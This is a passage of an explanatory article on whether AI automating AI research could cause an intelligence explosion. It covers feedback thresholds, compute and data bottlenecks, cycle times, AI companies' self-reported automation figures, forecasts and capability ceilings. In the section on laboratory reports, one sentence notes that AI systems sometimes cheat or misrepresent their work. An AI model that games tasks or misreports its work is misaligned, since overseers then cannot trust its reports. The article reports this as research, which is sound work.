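| 10 times | 7% | yes |

The highest estimate, from Epoch AI's Ho, would reverse the result. An error in the other direction is also possible. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of effort achieves less, and the threshold is higher.

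The 9 per cent is also an average over 16 points. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return is probably rising. Two of them, in a note for METR (2026), call their calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues interpret the same result as a gap that newer systems are probably closing.

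Burtsev (2026) argues in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that data from a single company might understate the feedback, because companies learn from one another's papers, products and former employees. For example, if there are two companies, an improvement at either one might lead to a further improvement 70 per cent as large at the same company and another 40 per cent as large at the other. Neither company could sustain the feedback alone, but across both, each improvement would lead to further improvements totalling 110 per cent of its size, so the feedback would sustain itself.

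### What could hold the loop back

AI systems that do research need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, and that most of the rest went on experiments. If a million AI researchers had to share the same number of chips, most might spend their time waiting for results.

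Whether AI improving AI would lead to an intelligence explosion depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by studying how AI companies shifted their spending when the relative prices of staff and computing changed, but the results were inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers don't know whether they do. A small experiment may miss what happens at full scale, but researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, and a large AI workforce might improve these predictions.

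A related problem is that the best algorithms may need large computers to show their worth. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that software for pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text) had improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with a simple formula:

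ability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is the computing power available for training and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 1,000, raising A from 10 to 1,000 makes the system a hundred times better, but raising A further does nothing until T increases. The pattern also has a less worrying explanation. Companies may have developed algorithms that suit large computers because they kept building larger computers, and might have found different algorithms if they had stopped building larger ones.

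AI may also be much better at improving some parts of AI development than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) argues that agents do well where they can test ideas quickly and cheaply, for example by changing the instructions or software around a model. Pretraining is harder for them to improve, because finding out whether a change works takes a long and expensive run. If two parts of training cost the same and AI makes one of them free, overall efficiency only doubles. Some parts also have little room for improvement, since software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls because it is held back by the parts AI has not yet improved.

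Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues say that internet text will probably grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. But AI can also train on tasks whose results can be checked, which doesn't depend on that text. AI research contains many such tasks, so AI could keep improving AI even while it improved much more slowly at biology or law. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

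More revenue could ease several of these limits at once. A company with better models earns more and can buy more chips and data to improve its next models. This loop works even if software progress slows, but power stations and chip factories take years to build.

### How long each cycle takes

Ord emphasises that AI systems need time to design, train and test their successors, whereas the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if a better system could start improving its successor instantly. He calls this delay the generation time, by analogy with populations and epidemics. It limits the speed of growth much as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's reactor.

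Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², and A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the system can use its gains only once per unit of time, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every step. Ord proves that A can reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycles shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time.

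Solomonoff gave an old example of how AI improving AI could lead to an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Nobody expects this to happen, because factories don't speed up along with the AIs. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can now last three months or more. They suggest that companies could shorten each round of improvement by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by using more efficient training to reach a given ability sooner.

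A limit on cycle time rules out literal infinity, which hardly anyone in the field expected, but not an explosion in the sense of the joint assessment. Four three-month cycles fit in a year, which in the example is enough for an 1,800-fold gain. If each cycle instead brought a 50 per cent gain, the gain over a year would be fivefold, which is not much faster than the recent trend. The size of the gain from each cycle matters most for the next few years.

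### What the laboratories report

AI companies have started to publish measures of how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI that designs its own successor without human help does not exist yet and is not inevitable, but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The company's figures for its own use of AI have risen quickly.

| Anthropic's measure | Earlier | Later |
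|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code that AI wrote | low single digits (January 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | baseline (2024) | about 8 times as many (second quarter of 2026) |
| Share of cases in which AI made a better research decision than people | 50% (models released in 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

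The last measure is the most relevant to an explosion, and its rise in five months is striking. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the figure measures the share of work AI did, not how much faster research went. By the bottleneck calculation, if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest continued at its old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. In practice, AI also helps with the rest.

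The two measures of code are weaker evidence. In the study of GitHub developers, much more code led to modestly more finished software, and the same could happen at AI companies. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported is an impression, and technical workers in METR's survey reported smaller gains, between 1.4 and 2 times. Anthropic has not reported a sustained doubling in the overall pace of its progress.

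The systems are also still unreliable at some tasks. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days, and that AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. Kirgis and colleagues had research papers by AI agents graded, and found that the agents were good at engineering but poor at judging which ideas to pursue. If judgement limits AI research, more engineering will bring diminishing returns. But Anthropic's figures on research decisions suggest that the systems' judgement is improving too, at least for small choices.

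A sustained doubling would be easier to interpret than any of these measures, but the pace of progress can also mislead. In Burtsev's model, a company that spends ten times as much on research progresses faster, but the extra spending doesn't change whether its loop is self-sustaining. A loop can also become self-sustaining while its growth is still too slow to notice. Burtsev recommends measuring how much each generation of AI adds to the productivity of the research that produces the next one.

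Forecasts vary widely, as the evidence would suggest. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 per cent, that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. This is compatible with the METR forecasts, because AI could build its own successor without progress becoming three times as fast. Chan and colleagues say that some tentative extrapolations have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. The boldest of these forecasts is *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

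Chan and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare now, because an explosion could happen faster than laws can be passed or safeguards tested. One of their examples is that a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be made, shipped and injected into one person at a time. They want companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Better data on that division would also make the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues less uncertain.

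### Speed and ceilings

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is about how fast AI improves. If there is a limit on what AI can do, an explosion would get AI there sooner, but it would not change the limit or show where it is.

Suppose software efficiency triples every year and can rise to at most ten times its present level. AI would reach that ceiling in about two years at the ordinary pace, or in about 11 weeks if progress were ten times faster. If the ceiling were a million times the present level, reaching it would take about 12.6 years at the ordinary pace or 15 months at the faster one. The two explosions could look identical for the first few weeks, but the lower ceiling would leave AI modestly better than before, while the higher one could leave it beyond anything people have experienced.

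Burtsev's model shows how an approaching ceiling ends an explosion. He measures progress as a share, x, of the distance to the limit of the current research approach. The loop is self-sustaining while this number is above 1:

g × (1 − x)/β

Here g is the strength of the feedback and β sets how quickly research gets harder as AI approaches the limit. If g is 5 and β is 2, the number starts at 2.5 and falls to 1 when x reaches 60 per cent. AI would still improve after that, but each gain would contribute less than the last. As long as g is bounded, the number always falls below 1 before AI reaches the limit.

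Burtsev warns that this limit applies to a particular way of building AI, and that a new idea could raise it. Ord makes a similar point about his own curves. Accelerating growth may describe most of the rise very well and then fail near the limit, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of an epidemic but fails as it runs out of people to infect. The early part of the curve therefore can't be used to predict how high the limit is.

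A strong explosion is therefore consistent with a low ceiling. Chollet could be wrong that an explosion is impossible and still be right that clever people are close to the best possible learning efficiency. Automated research would then soon produce systems that learned slightly better than people, and the main change would be how many of them there were and how fast they ran. Ability could also rise far above the human level over several decades without an explosion, if the ceiling were high and r were a little below 1.
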